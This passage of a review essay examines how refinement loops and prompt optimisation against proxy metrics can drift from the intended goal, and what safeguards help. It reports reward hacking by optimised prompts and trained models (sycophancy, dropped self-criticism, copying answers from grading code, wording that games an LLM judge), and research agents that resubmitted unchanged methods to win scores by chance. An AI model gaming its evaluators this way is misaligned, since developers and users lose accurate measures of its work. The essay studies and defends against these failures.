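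In the word-chain setting, Biddulph and Carroll compared prompts and trained models that hacked more than 60% of the time. The prompts stated the exploit in 93% of cases when they had asked the optimiser to look for exploits, and in 32% when they had not. The trained models stated it in their reasoning in 1% of cases.

The 93% figure is partly circular because the optimiser was instructed to write exploits into the prompt. Three of the study's four versions of GEPA included this instruction, and two of those also showed the optimiser replies from a model trained with reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll argue that being able to ask for exploits is an advantage of prompt optimisation, which is true for a developer hunting for flaws in a metric. For a developer who only wants a better prompt, the relevant figure is 32%, which comes from a single run. Ordinary GEPA rarely found the exploit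 in the word-chain and sycophancy settings. With hinted questions, the instruction made almost no difference, and 95% of all the prompts mentioned the trick.

The comparison with reinforcement learning also favours prompts because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately chose exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning, so the trained models didn't need to write them down. Biddulph and Carroll don't expect prompts to have this advantage for complex exploits, such as those in coding, which a model usually has to plan in words.

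The size of the gap also depends on the judge. In the sycophancy setting, GPT-5 classified 45% of the reasoning samples from the trained models that hacked the most as stating the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll estimate that the figure would be about 75% with Claude Opus 5 as the judge. The two judges disagreed on 18% of the reasoning samples but only 4% of the prompts. Reasoning is harder to classify because a model may mention that a user trusts AI and then agree with the user, without connecting the two.

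### Deleting the exploit

An exploit in a prompt can be deleted without retraining the model. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitisation. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a description of the exploit and had it remove the matching instructions, standing in for a human editor. On average, the proxy reward fell and the true reward rose. The paper gives exact figures for word chains:

| Prompt | True reward | Hacking rate |
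|---|---|---|
| After GEPA | 0.392 | 47.0% |
| Sanitised, with the exploit described | 0.492 | 24.7% |
| Sanitised, with only a general definition of hacking | 0.412 | 43.4% |

Self-criticism makes up half of the true reward, so the drop of 22.3 percentage points in hacking would by itself raise the true reward by about 0.11. The actual rise was 0.10. Sanitisation therefore restored the self-criticism and left the quality of the chains about the same (roughly 0.25 before and 0.23 after), as a good edit should. However, the averages have standard errors of 0.03 to 0.05.

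The general definition worked about as well as the specific one in the other two settings. It failed for word chains because the sanitiser had no information that users were asking for a critique, so it did not treat an instruction to leave the critique out as a problem. Whoever edits a prompt therefore needs to know what task it is for.

Length is another obstacle. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's final prompts were often about twice as long as the initial ones. Biddulph and Carroll had a model try removing different parts of a prompt and found that most prompts could be cut by more than half while keeping at least 95% of their reward. The shortened versions still stated the exploit.

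### A prompt that adopted the judge's vocabulary

In the best-known production case, mentioned earlier, the pass rate given by an LLM judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The case comes from the same report as the deleted tax rules. The system had to decide whether a contract clause broke company policy, quote the offending words and explain the problem. The judge compared each explanation with one a human reviewer had written.

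This judge weighted certain standard terms heavily. The optimiser instructed the system to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of them. According to Wahi, nothing in the earlier revisions had pointed to this weighting, so the optimiser found it through the score alone.

The case is good evidence that wording alone can raise a judge's score, but weaker evidence about the quality of the explanations. Precision did not change, but it measures whether the system finds real defects, and the report includes no human ratings of the explanations before and after. Some of the early failures may also have been undeserved. In another example from the report, the judge failed an explanation for lacking a standard phrase, even though it reached the same conclusion as the human reviewer.

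The size of the jump is also uncertain. The test suites with this kind of judge had at most 19 cases each, and no single number of cases up to 19 can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%. Either the judge scored a different number of explanations the second time, or the figures combine several suites.

### What reading a prompt can miss

An instruction to use standard terms looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about the judge's bias. Other harmful instructions are just as hard to recognise. Wahi gives the example of a numerical limit in a contract rule, which belongs in the prompt if it comes from a professional standard but is memorisation if the optimiser inferred it from three failed test cases. The rule could be worded identically in both cases.

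Biddulph and Carroll found prompts that caused hacking without describing it. When one prompt described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", the model copied the answer from the fake grading code more often. A prompt can also omit an exploit that the model already uses. In an early version of the word-chain task, the model rarely criticised its own work under any prompt, so the optimised prompts did not include an instruction to avoid self-criticism.

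Even a careful reader may not be able to predict what a change to a prompt will do. In Wahi's system, an LLM reviewer approved each revision before it was tested, but six approved revisions lowered the pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions that would reduce accuracy. The resulting prompt included trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, and lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on 30 competition mathematics problems from 76% to 10%. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer, so the model may still have solved many of the problems.

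### Comparing weights, selection and prompts

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi argues that ways of optimising a model can't be ranked by their exposure to reward hacking solely on how far they can move the model from its original behaviour. On that measure, training would seem the most exposed, because it can change almost anything, while best-of-n only selects from what the model already writes.

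Distance does set a limit. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, and d is the KL divergence from the original model, then

change in the proxy gap ≤ M · √(d/2)

This is only an upper bound, and a method that moves far may move away from the proxy's errors. In Wahi's counterexample, all three possible outputs have a true quality of 0, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1.

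| | Output 1 | Output 2 (overrated) | Output 3 | KL divergence | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Large change | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Small change | 33.3% | 40% | 26.7% | 0.013 | 0.40 |

Under the formula, the large change could widen the gap by at most 0.37, but the gap shrinks. The small change widens the gap by 0.07, close to the formula's limit of 0.08.

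If one method can produce every behaviour that another can, its worst possible gap between proxy and goal is at least as large. This doesn't determine which behaviours an optimiser will find. In two of Biddulph and Carroll's three settings, no prompt matched the proxy reward that reinforcement learning reached, though reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many model calls. On ordinary benchmarks, Agrawal and colleagues found that the prompt optimiser GEPA beat reinforcement learning on five tasks out of six.

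Wahi also works through an example with five outputs and an average true quality of 0.31 at the start. In one version, the proxy overrates two rare outputs. In the other, it overrates the most common one. Simple formulas stand in for the three methods, and each has a limit on how hard it can optimise. The table shows true quality at that limit. (The 0.09 and 0.00 come from applying Wahi's formulas.)

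| Method | Proxy overrates rare outputs | Proxy overrates a common output |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the weights | 0.40, after a peak of 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Best of 4,096 | 0.10, after a peak of 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Changing the prompt | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The prompt does best when flaws are rare, because its limit stops it from concentrating on them. The same limit gives almost no protection against a common flaw, and the prompt then ends up slightly worse than the weights. The good result with rare flaws also depends on where Wahi set the limit, since with a looser one the prompt's true quality would eventually fall to 0.10 too.

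These calculations use invented outputs, and real prompts do not follow such a neat formula. In best-of-n, the number of candidates limits the KL divergence, but capping a prompt's length or the number of edits does not, as the remark about honey shows. To know how far a new prompt has moved the model, a developer has to compare its outputs before and after the change.

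## When refinement brings gains that people or independent tests confirm

In several studies, refinement improved outputs on measures that the loop didn't use, such as blind comparisons by people or a held-out test. The gains were largest when the first draft was weak and the feedback contained information the model didn't have, and most of them came in the first round or two.

### How LLM-ReSum revises a summary

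*LLM-ReSum*, the summarisation loop from the study that compared metrics with human ratings, works as follows:

1. A model writes a summary of the document.
2. An LLM judge rates its clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality from 1 to 5, and gives a reason for each rating in a sentence or two.
3. If every rating is at least 4, the loop returns the summary unrevised.
4. Otherwise the model receives the ratings and reasons for the qualities that fell below 4, together with the document and the previous summary, and writes a new version. (The published prompt has room for all four ratings.)
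5. If no version passes within three revisions, the loop returns the version whose lowest rating is highest.

Under the last rule, a version that scores 3 on every quality beats one that scores 5 on three qualities and 2 on accuracy. The algorithm as printed never rates its third revision, so it can't return that revision.

These are the average ratings of the summaries that began below 4, before and after the loop:

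| Source | Accuracy | Coverage | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 3.20 → 4.25 | 3.30 → 4.20 | 4.05 → 4.25 |
| Daily Mail | 3.83 → 4.17 | 3.00 → 4.17 | 4.00 → 4.50 |
| Arxiv | 4.00 → 4.50 | 4.00 → 4.50 | 3.00 → 4.50 |
| PubMed | 3.00 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 4.00 | 4.00 → 4.33 |
| Patents | 3.00 → 4.00 | 3.67 → 4.00 | 4.00 → 4.33 |

The paper's headline gains are a 33% rise in accuracy (from 3 to 4 on PubMed and patents) and a 39% rise in coverage (from 3 to 4.17 on the Daily Mail). No average over all summaries, weak and strong, rose by more than 0.5%.

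The paper doesn't give the number of weak summaries, but it was probably small. If the judge's ratings are whole numbers, the smallest groups that fit these averages are 20 summaries from CNN, six from the Daily Mail, three each from PubMed and the patents, and two from Arxiv. Average accuracy rose by 1.05 points among the weak CNN summaries but by about 0.02 points across all CNN summaries, so the loop seems to have improved only about one in fifty.

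The ratings also appear to come from the judge inside the loop, so the independent evidence is the human test. Revising until the judge gives a 4 will produce more 4s, and a summary that the judge underrated by chance will tend to score higher next time even if it is no better.

### What the human evaluators preferred

For that test, the researchers randomly chose 90 documents, 30 each from news, scientific papers and patents. Three graduate students in computer science compared the first summary of each document with the refined one, without knowing which was which, and explained each choice in writing. (The paper's results table lists 29 evaluators.) After one exclusion, 89 comparisons per evaluator remained.

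The evaluators preferred the refined summary overall in 89% of cases, for coverage in 97%, for accuracy in 62% and for clarity in only 46%. The loop was evidently good at adding missing information. The result for accuracy is much less certain, because the margin of error with 89 documents is about ten points either way. The paper doesn't report the lengths of the summaries in this test, so longer summaries may account for part of the preference.

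The human result is also hard to reconcile with the ratings. If the loop left nearly all ordinary summaries unchanged, most pairs in a random sample would have been identical, and the evaluators would have had no reason to prefer either summary. Most of the pairs must therefore have differed, and the paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps the researchers ran the revision step regardless of the ratings. In that case, the 89% shows that people liked revised summaries in general, and only the loop's own judge supports the claim that the loop improves weak ones.

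### Self-Refine and revision without outside help

To evaluate Self-Refine in 2023, Madaan and colleagues had people choose blind between first and refined outputs on some of the tasks that lacked an automatic metric, such as writing dialogue replies and inventing acronyms. They also used GPT-4 in place of human judges, and reported that its preferences correlated with human preferences at 82% for reversing sentiment, 71% for dialogue and 68% for acronyms. The main results table doesn't separate human judgments from GPT-4's.

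Some of the gains in that table look larger than they are. When GPT-4 wrote the dialogue replies, the refined reply won 74.6% of comparisons and the first reply won 25.4%, and the paper reports the 49.2-point difference as the improvement. But two equally good replies would each win half the time, so the refined replies were 24.6 points above an even split. That is still a strong preference, but it isn't comparable with a 49.2-point rise in the share of problems solved. The paper's average gain of about 20 points combines both kinds of figure.

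A later use of Self-Refine suggests that length may explain some such preferences. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) refined the examples used to train a model, then tested the model on separate benchmarks scored by LLM judges. When Self-Refine had revised the answers in the training data, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 5.91% to 7.32%. The length-corrected win rate barely changed, from 11.90% to 11.81%, and results on the other two benchmarks were slightly worse than with the original data. Revising unclear questions with comments from a rubric raised the corrected win rate to 18.78%.

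In 2023, Huang and colleagues raised doubts about models revising their answers without outside help. Those doubts have mostly held up on reasoning tasks, where answers are scored against a key rather than by preference, except when a model can easily check its own answer. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) measured how much information each revision added about the correct answer, across up to five revisions by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. A single round of reflection added almost nothing or did harm, and further rounds didn't help. The study recommends using the computing time for fresh attempts or outside checks instead.

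### Why models don't use all of the feedback

If revision works because of outside feedback, perfect feedback should fix nearly every error. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine sets of questions with known answers. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini read the correct answer, the worked solution if there was one, and all the previous attempts, then explained what had gone wrong without revealing the correct answer. The model under test could try again up to ten times and stopped once it was right, so its accuracy could not fall.

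With better feedback, Llama 4 Maverick ended with 22 of the 30 AIME 2024 competition problems correct, compared with 14 when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But progress slowed sharply after two to four rounds, and every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback it received. Even the best models finished 15 to 25 points below that level on AIME and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

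Each GPQA question has four choices, so a model that ruled out every rejected choice would be right by its fourth attempt. Yet Maverick reached only about 86% when told only that its answer was wrong. The models often went back to a choice they had already learned was incorrect.

The researchers had another model, o4-mini, classify why Claude 3.7 still got some questions wrong after all its attempts. Depending on the task and on whether Claude used extended reasoning, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to Claude failing to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. People who labelled a sample by hand agreed with 96% of its classifications. But some of the error percentages are based on very few questions. One GPQA figure is 85.7%, which could be six questions out of seven.

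Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause but mostly ruled out possibilities. Models that were more confident in their first answer were no more resistant to correction. Neither the familiarity of the subject nor the number of reasoning steps made a clear difference, and different models got stuck on different questions. Making the models' word choices more varied in later rounds barely helped. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding any that had already proved wrong helped more, but the models still fell short of their targets.

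These models date from early 2025. Newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol almost always fix violations of explicit rules when given exact error reports, but a model that follows every correction to its word count can still fail to understand a correction to its mathematics.

### How much each round adds

Self-Refine's results by round, averaged over three models, show how much the value of repetition varies between tasks:

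| Task | First draft | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | 22.0 | 27.0 | 27.9 | 28.8 |
| Reversing sentiment | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 36.8 |
| Including up to 30 concepts | 29.0 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |

Newer measurements show a similar pattern. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested seven models on repairing their own programs for HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. The first repair raised each model's pass rate the most, with gains ranging from 2.4 points for Qwen3, which had the least left to fix, to 9.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second helped less, and the third and fourth hardly helped at all. These pass rates count as independent evidence only if the programs were graded on different tests from the ones that guided the repairs.

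More rounds of refinement can help when the problem is harder. In *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.5 wrote equations for how living tissue responds to stretching or compression. The fit to brain tissue data improved slightly after one refinement and not after the next, but the fit to skin data, the hardest set in the study, improved every time.

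Each round uses about the same resources but brings a smaller benefit, so at some point another round is no longer worth running. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) proves that under these conditions the best stopping rule uses a single threshold that stays the same from round to round. In its experiments with three models, such a rule consistently beat a fixed number of rounds. The table above shows why a fixed number is a poor choice. If a round must bring at least two points of improvement to be worth running, it makes sense to revise code once, the concept sentences three times, and the sentiment task not at all.

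A simpler rule is to stop when the text stops changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) had GPT-5.5 repeatedly revise the abstracts of machine-learning papers, and found that most of the editing happened in the first few rounds. After that, the model left the text almost unchanged. Stopping there saves money, but the study measured the size of the edits, not their quality. A text can stop changing because it is good or because it has reached the style the model tends to produce.

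### Revising from experts' comments

*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, by contrast, relied on people for both the feedback and the final judgement. In the main survey rounds, 411 finance professionals compared model-written business briefs, voted for the best and commented on it. A model then revised the briefs in two ways, using either the comments or only the votes. Finally, 100 other professionals rated the winning briefs and their two revisions across 50 questions without knowing which was which, producing 500 evaluations.

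| Version | Average rating out of 10 | Questions on which it rated highest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.87 | 18 |
| Revised from comments | 7.33 | 22 |
| Revised from votes | 7.29 | 10 |

Both revisions were significantly better than the original. The researchers had expected comments to work better than votes, but the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.70). Of the evaluators who chose the comment-based version as best, 52% thought it needed no further work, compared with 42% for the original and 41% for the vote-based version. This difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.55).

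It is therefore unclear how much the written comments contributed. A model that knew only which brief had won did about as well. A model told simply to improve the brief might have too, but the study didn't test that. Votes worked better than comments on some questions. In one case, the vote-based revision cut a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the comment-based revision kept most of the irrelevant material.

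The briefs that started weakest improved the most, by up to four points, and those that started at 9 or 10 lost an average of 2.2 points. The correlation between a brief's starting rating and its gain was −0.90. Part of this is probably regression to the mean. Each brief's rating is an average from only about ten people, whose ratings varied widely, so it could easily be half a point too high or too low. A brief rated too low by chance would seem to improve even if the revision did nothing. The researchers also attributed part of the decline to the restructuring, which made the strongest briefs less specific.

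The evaluators judged how useful and well written the briefs were, but did not systematically check the figures in them. The researchers warn that revision can introduce invented facts, and advise against relying on the method without a separate check when numerical accuracy matters.

### Agents that refine research methods

An AI agent can also refine a research method by running an experiment, reading the result and revising the method. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) applied this to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train it out of a small model. Each method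 had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. When results are uneven, the geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 54% but the geometric mean is 19%. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

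The gains also appeared on measures that the agents had not optimised. For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Because Chen and colleagues then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, they ran another test with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations. Petri is also a proxy, but they had not used it for selection in these runs. In this test, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

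Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team of agents optimised only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material that a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the team hadn't seen, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three more teams each worked on a single benchmark for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers). All three made progress on their own benchmark, but their winning methods brought almost no average improvement on the others.

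Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not guarantee a better result. In a variant of the experiment, the agents could only try methods that an LLM judge considered original. On sycophancy, this restriction produced a higher score than the ordinary search but a worse Petri result, which was barely better than the untrained model's. On power seeking, it produced about the same score as the ordinary search and a much better Petri result.

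Two other results from the study are weaker evidence. The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers, but the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of about 150 attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 also trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, close to the released model's 72%, but it was optimising the Petri score itself, so the result has no independent confirmation.

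The researchers also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance, deliberately exploiting the winner's curse. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method.

These methods worked partly because an experiment could show whether an idea was good. Much research has no such test, and models are still poor judges of ideas on paper. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the August results, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another experienced researcher. With so few pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that the people spent too little time on each proposal, about ten minutes,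 and that the model wrote too little and couldn't search the web.

Models are also too generous when they judge research proposals. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), they approved about 65% of the proposals that experts considered unsound. A stricter prompt led them to catch about 85% of the unsound ones, but their overall accuracy measure (macro F1) rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so they must also have rejected many more sound proposals. A loop that refined proposals against such a judge would get little useful guidance. The success on measurable failures doesn't remove the danger described in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is that convincing research can contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice.

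### When another round is worthwhile

For answers that are simply right or wrong, a short calculation shows why the same loop can help in one study and do harm in another. Let a be the share of answers that are right before a round, f the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. The share of right answers then changes by

(1 − a) · f − a · b

The table shows how many right answers a round of revision can make wrong before it lowers overall accuracy, assuming it fixes a fifth of the answers that were already wrong.

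| Right before revision | Break-even share of right answers spoiled |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 2.2% |
| 95.5% | 0.9% |

The stronger the first drafts are, the fewer mistakes revision can make and still improve them overall, and very strong drafts leave room for almost none. GPT-4 started at the level shown in the last row in Huang and colleagues' mathematics test, so it isn't surprising that unaided revision made its answers worse.

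Informative feedback makes a reviser more likely to fix wrong answers and less likely to spoil right ones. If the feedback arrives only when an answer is wrong, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, no right answers are spoiled. The reviser must also be able to act on the criticism, or it will fix few wrong answers however good the feedback is.

The same formula shows why a few rounds are usually enough. If f and b stay constant, repeated revision moves accuracy towards f/(f + b), whatever the starting accuracy. With f at 20% and b at 5%, that limit is 80%. A model that starts at 40% rises to 50%, 57.5% and 63.1%, gaining less each time, while one that starts at 95% drops to 91% after a single round. Real loops probably slow down sooner, because the model fixes the easiest errors first and f then falls.

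## Ways to keep refinement tied to the intended goal

Some safeguards limit how strongly a refinement loop optimizes its score, or make the score harder to exploit. They can run automatically in every round, but the right settings depend on how the score relates to true quality. Measuring that relationship requires evidence from outside the loop, such as hidden tests or human comparisons.

### Selecting less strictly

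Best-of-n always returns the candidate with the highest score. Softened best-of-n picks a candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores. If candidate i has score rᵢ, its chance is

P(i) = e^(λ·rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λ·rⱼ)

The setting λ controls how strict the selection is. For three candidates with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the chances are:

| λ | Scored 0.9 | Scored 0.8 | Scored 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
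| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | under 0.1% |

With a λ of 5, the method passes over the top candidate 43% of the time, whether that candidate is overrated or really is the best.

Khalaf and colleagues introduced best-of-Poisson, which randomizes the number of candidates. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always a candidate, generates that many outputs, and returns the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for any method with the same average score rank. Since μ doesn't have to be a whole number, it can be adjusted more finely than the n in best-of-n.

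Best-of-Poisson protects against exploits only if μ is chosen well. In the earlier example, where 1% of outputs were exploits, the chance of drawing no exploits is 0.99·e^(−0.01μ). With an average of eight candidates (μ = 7), that is 92.3%, the same as for an ordinary best-of-eight.

HedgeTune is a procedure for choosing n, λ or μ. It takes a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true-quality score, and converts the proxy scores to ranks. It then calculates the rate at which average true quality would change with the setting, and looks for the setting where that rate is zero. For best-of-n, the rate is the slope derived earlier, E[r(u)·(1/n + log u)].

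HedgeTune needs some true-quality scores. The proxy score keeps rising after true quality peaks, so proxy scores alone can't show where the peak is. Khalaf and colleagues suggest a one-time calibration with an LLM judge or a more expensive reward model, but HedgeTune would then find the peak of that second proxy. The labeled sample also has to include outputs that exploit the proxy. If 1% of outputs are exploits, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and HedgeTune would then recommend as many candidates as possible. With 300 outputs, the chance is 5%. Labeling extra outputs from the top of the ranking makes sense because exploits matter most there.

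In one version of Khalaf and colleagues' experiment with 60,000 answers, the proxy was misleading only for the top 5%. From about 50 candidates upwards, softened selection with the best λ raised true quality by about 10% compared with best-of-n. (They measured true quality here as the chance of beating a random answer by at least 10%.)

Another experiment used small reward models trained on preferences from a larger one, AlpacaRM, which measured true quality. When best-of-n overoptimised, softened selection reached about the same peak and then stayed nearly level as n grew. Softening therefore reduced the harm from choosing too large an n, but it did not produce better answers than best-of-n with the right n. In some runs the proxy was misleading from the start, and the best setting was to pick an answer at random. In others, true quality fell before it rose. That is a problem for HedgeTune,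 which looks for a point where the slope of true quality is zero, because that point can be the lowest as well as the highest.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a stricter limit, InferenceTimePessimism, which penalises heavy concentration on a few outputs more than a KL penalty does. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared it with softened best-of-n on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using up to 1,024 candidates. Softened best-of-n typically overoptimised in the end, while InferenceTimePessimism stopped improving early.

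Their own method, Best-of-Tails, adjusts the selection for each prompt. With λ defined as before, it gives a candidate with score r the weight

[1 + (α − 1)·λ·r]^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of softened best-of-n, while at α = 2 it grows only linearly with the score. With λ = 5, a candidate scoring 0.9 is 7.4 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 under the exponential weight, but only 1.6 times as likely under the linear one. Best-of-Tails raises α when many candidates have scores near the maximum, since the risk of overoptimisation is greater then, according to the paper's theory.

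Best-of-Tails generally gave better results than either fixed rule. But the estimate behind α is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, and it uses only proxy scores. Best-of-Tails would therefore treat a pool of excellent answers and a pool of overrated ones the same way if their scores were identical.

### Combining several scores

An ensemble combines the scores of several metrics, so that an output has to satisfy more than one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Ensembles whose members were separately pretrained, the first and longest stage of training, did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage, but some flaws were still common to every member. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. Averaging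 removes independent errors but leaves shared ones, and models built from the same base model tend to share errors.

The effect of shared errors has a simple formula. If J judges have equally large errors, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, the panel is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ for nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

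The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. These comparisons slightly favor the best judge, because Kohli identified it after seeing the results. A bigger worry for a refinement loop is that the judges were wrong 9.1% of the time even when all nine agreed. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since the test deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

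In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested ensembles of judges in best-of-n selection, with 32 candidate answers to each grade-school mathematics problem. An ensemble of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The ensemble was right on only 12 of the 120 test problems, although 44 had a correct answer among the candidates. It got only one more problem right when it used the lowest of the five scores, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement, than when it averaged the scores. The model writing the answers was very weak, so these results may not hold for stronger models.

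### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic scoring lowers an answer's score when the metric is probably unreliable for answers of that kind. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network does this well for answers like those in its training data and badly for unusual ones, so its error works as a measure of unfamiliarity:

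cautious score = proxy score − c · prediction error

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. Training the network requires example prompts and ordinary answers, but no human ratings. The table shows accuracy when selecting from 512 answers generated by Llama 3.2 3B. The network had been trained only on GSM8K, the grade-school problems.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
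|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the combination avoided most of the decline seen with the reward model alone at large n. But the penalty alone, which favors the most ordinary answer, did nearly as well there and better on the other two tests, so the reward model contributed little or did harm.

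Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In a published example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. The cautious score ranked it 996th. Yu and colleagues think its format probably made it look unfamiliar.

The method is harder to apply to revisions, because a good revision may differ from anything the model would ordinarily write, and the penalty would then lower its score. Training the network on revised answers would reduce this problem, but if some of those answers exploited the metric, the network would learn to treat the exploit as normal.

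### Disagreement as an alarm

When metrics disagree about an output, at least one of them is wrong, and a person should look at it. In the Icelandic translations that turned into Chinese, the word-matching scores fell while the learned metrics rose. (MintAdjust uses the same kind of disagreement to correct a score.)

Agreement is much weaker evidence. Suppose five judges have errors with a variance of 1. Afrin and Shihab's formulas then give:

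| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average score | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The judges agree most when their average is least reliable. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If five judges all give an essay an 8, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and have a confident tone that raises every judge's score by three points.

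An alarm based on several metrics works best when they are of different kinds, such as a word-matching score, a factual-consistency checker and a reward model. The alarm should not be part of the feedback or the selection rule. If a loop rejects every output that triggers the alarm, it will favour outputs that score well on all the metrics without meeting the intended goal.

### Fresh evaluators and hidden tests

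The easiest independent check is a new conversation in which an evaluator reads only the task and the current version. As in the essay experiment, this removes the influence of earlier drafts and comments, but not any preference the model brings to every conversation.

For code, hidden tests serve the same purpose, as long as the agent can't read them. Adding harder visible tests and asking the agent to review its own search both had mixed results, so neither replaces hidden tests.

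Wahi describes a canary, a test item with a deliberately wrong reference answer that ordinary reasoning shouldn't produce. If the system gives that answer, it may have had access to the answer key. A coincidence or a bug can also produce the answer, so a match is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating. Canary results should stay out of the quality score because they would reward wrong answers.

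### How many human comparisons are enough

The most direct test of a refinement loop is to show people the first and final versions in random order, without saying which is which, and ask which one serves the purpose better. If the loop made no difference, the final version would win about half the time. With 200 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5 / 200) = 0.069

or about 7 points either way. A result of 60% would then be good evidence of improvement, while 55% would be consistent with no difference.

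Planning requires a larger number, because a real preference of 55% will often produce a lower result by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference p, a test needs about

n = [1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

| True preference for the final version | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

With 200 comparisons, a true 55% preference would reach statistical significance about 29% of the time. The 224 QuAC answers that changed in the ProMiSe study would have given a margin of error of 6.5 points, enough to detect a strong preference but not a slight one.

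These figures assume that each comparison uses a different output. If ten people judge the same 20 pairs, they produce 200 verdicts but only 20 pairs' worth of evidence about how the loop performs on new material. The sample should contain only outputs that the loop changed, because identical pairs dilute the result. The share of outputs that changed is worth reporting separately.

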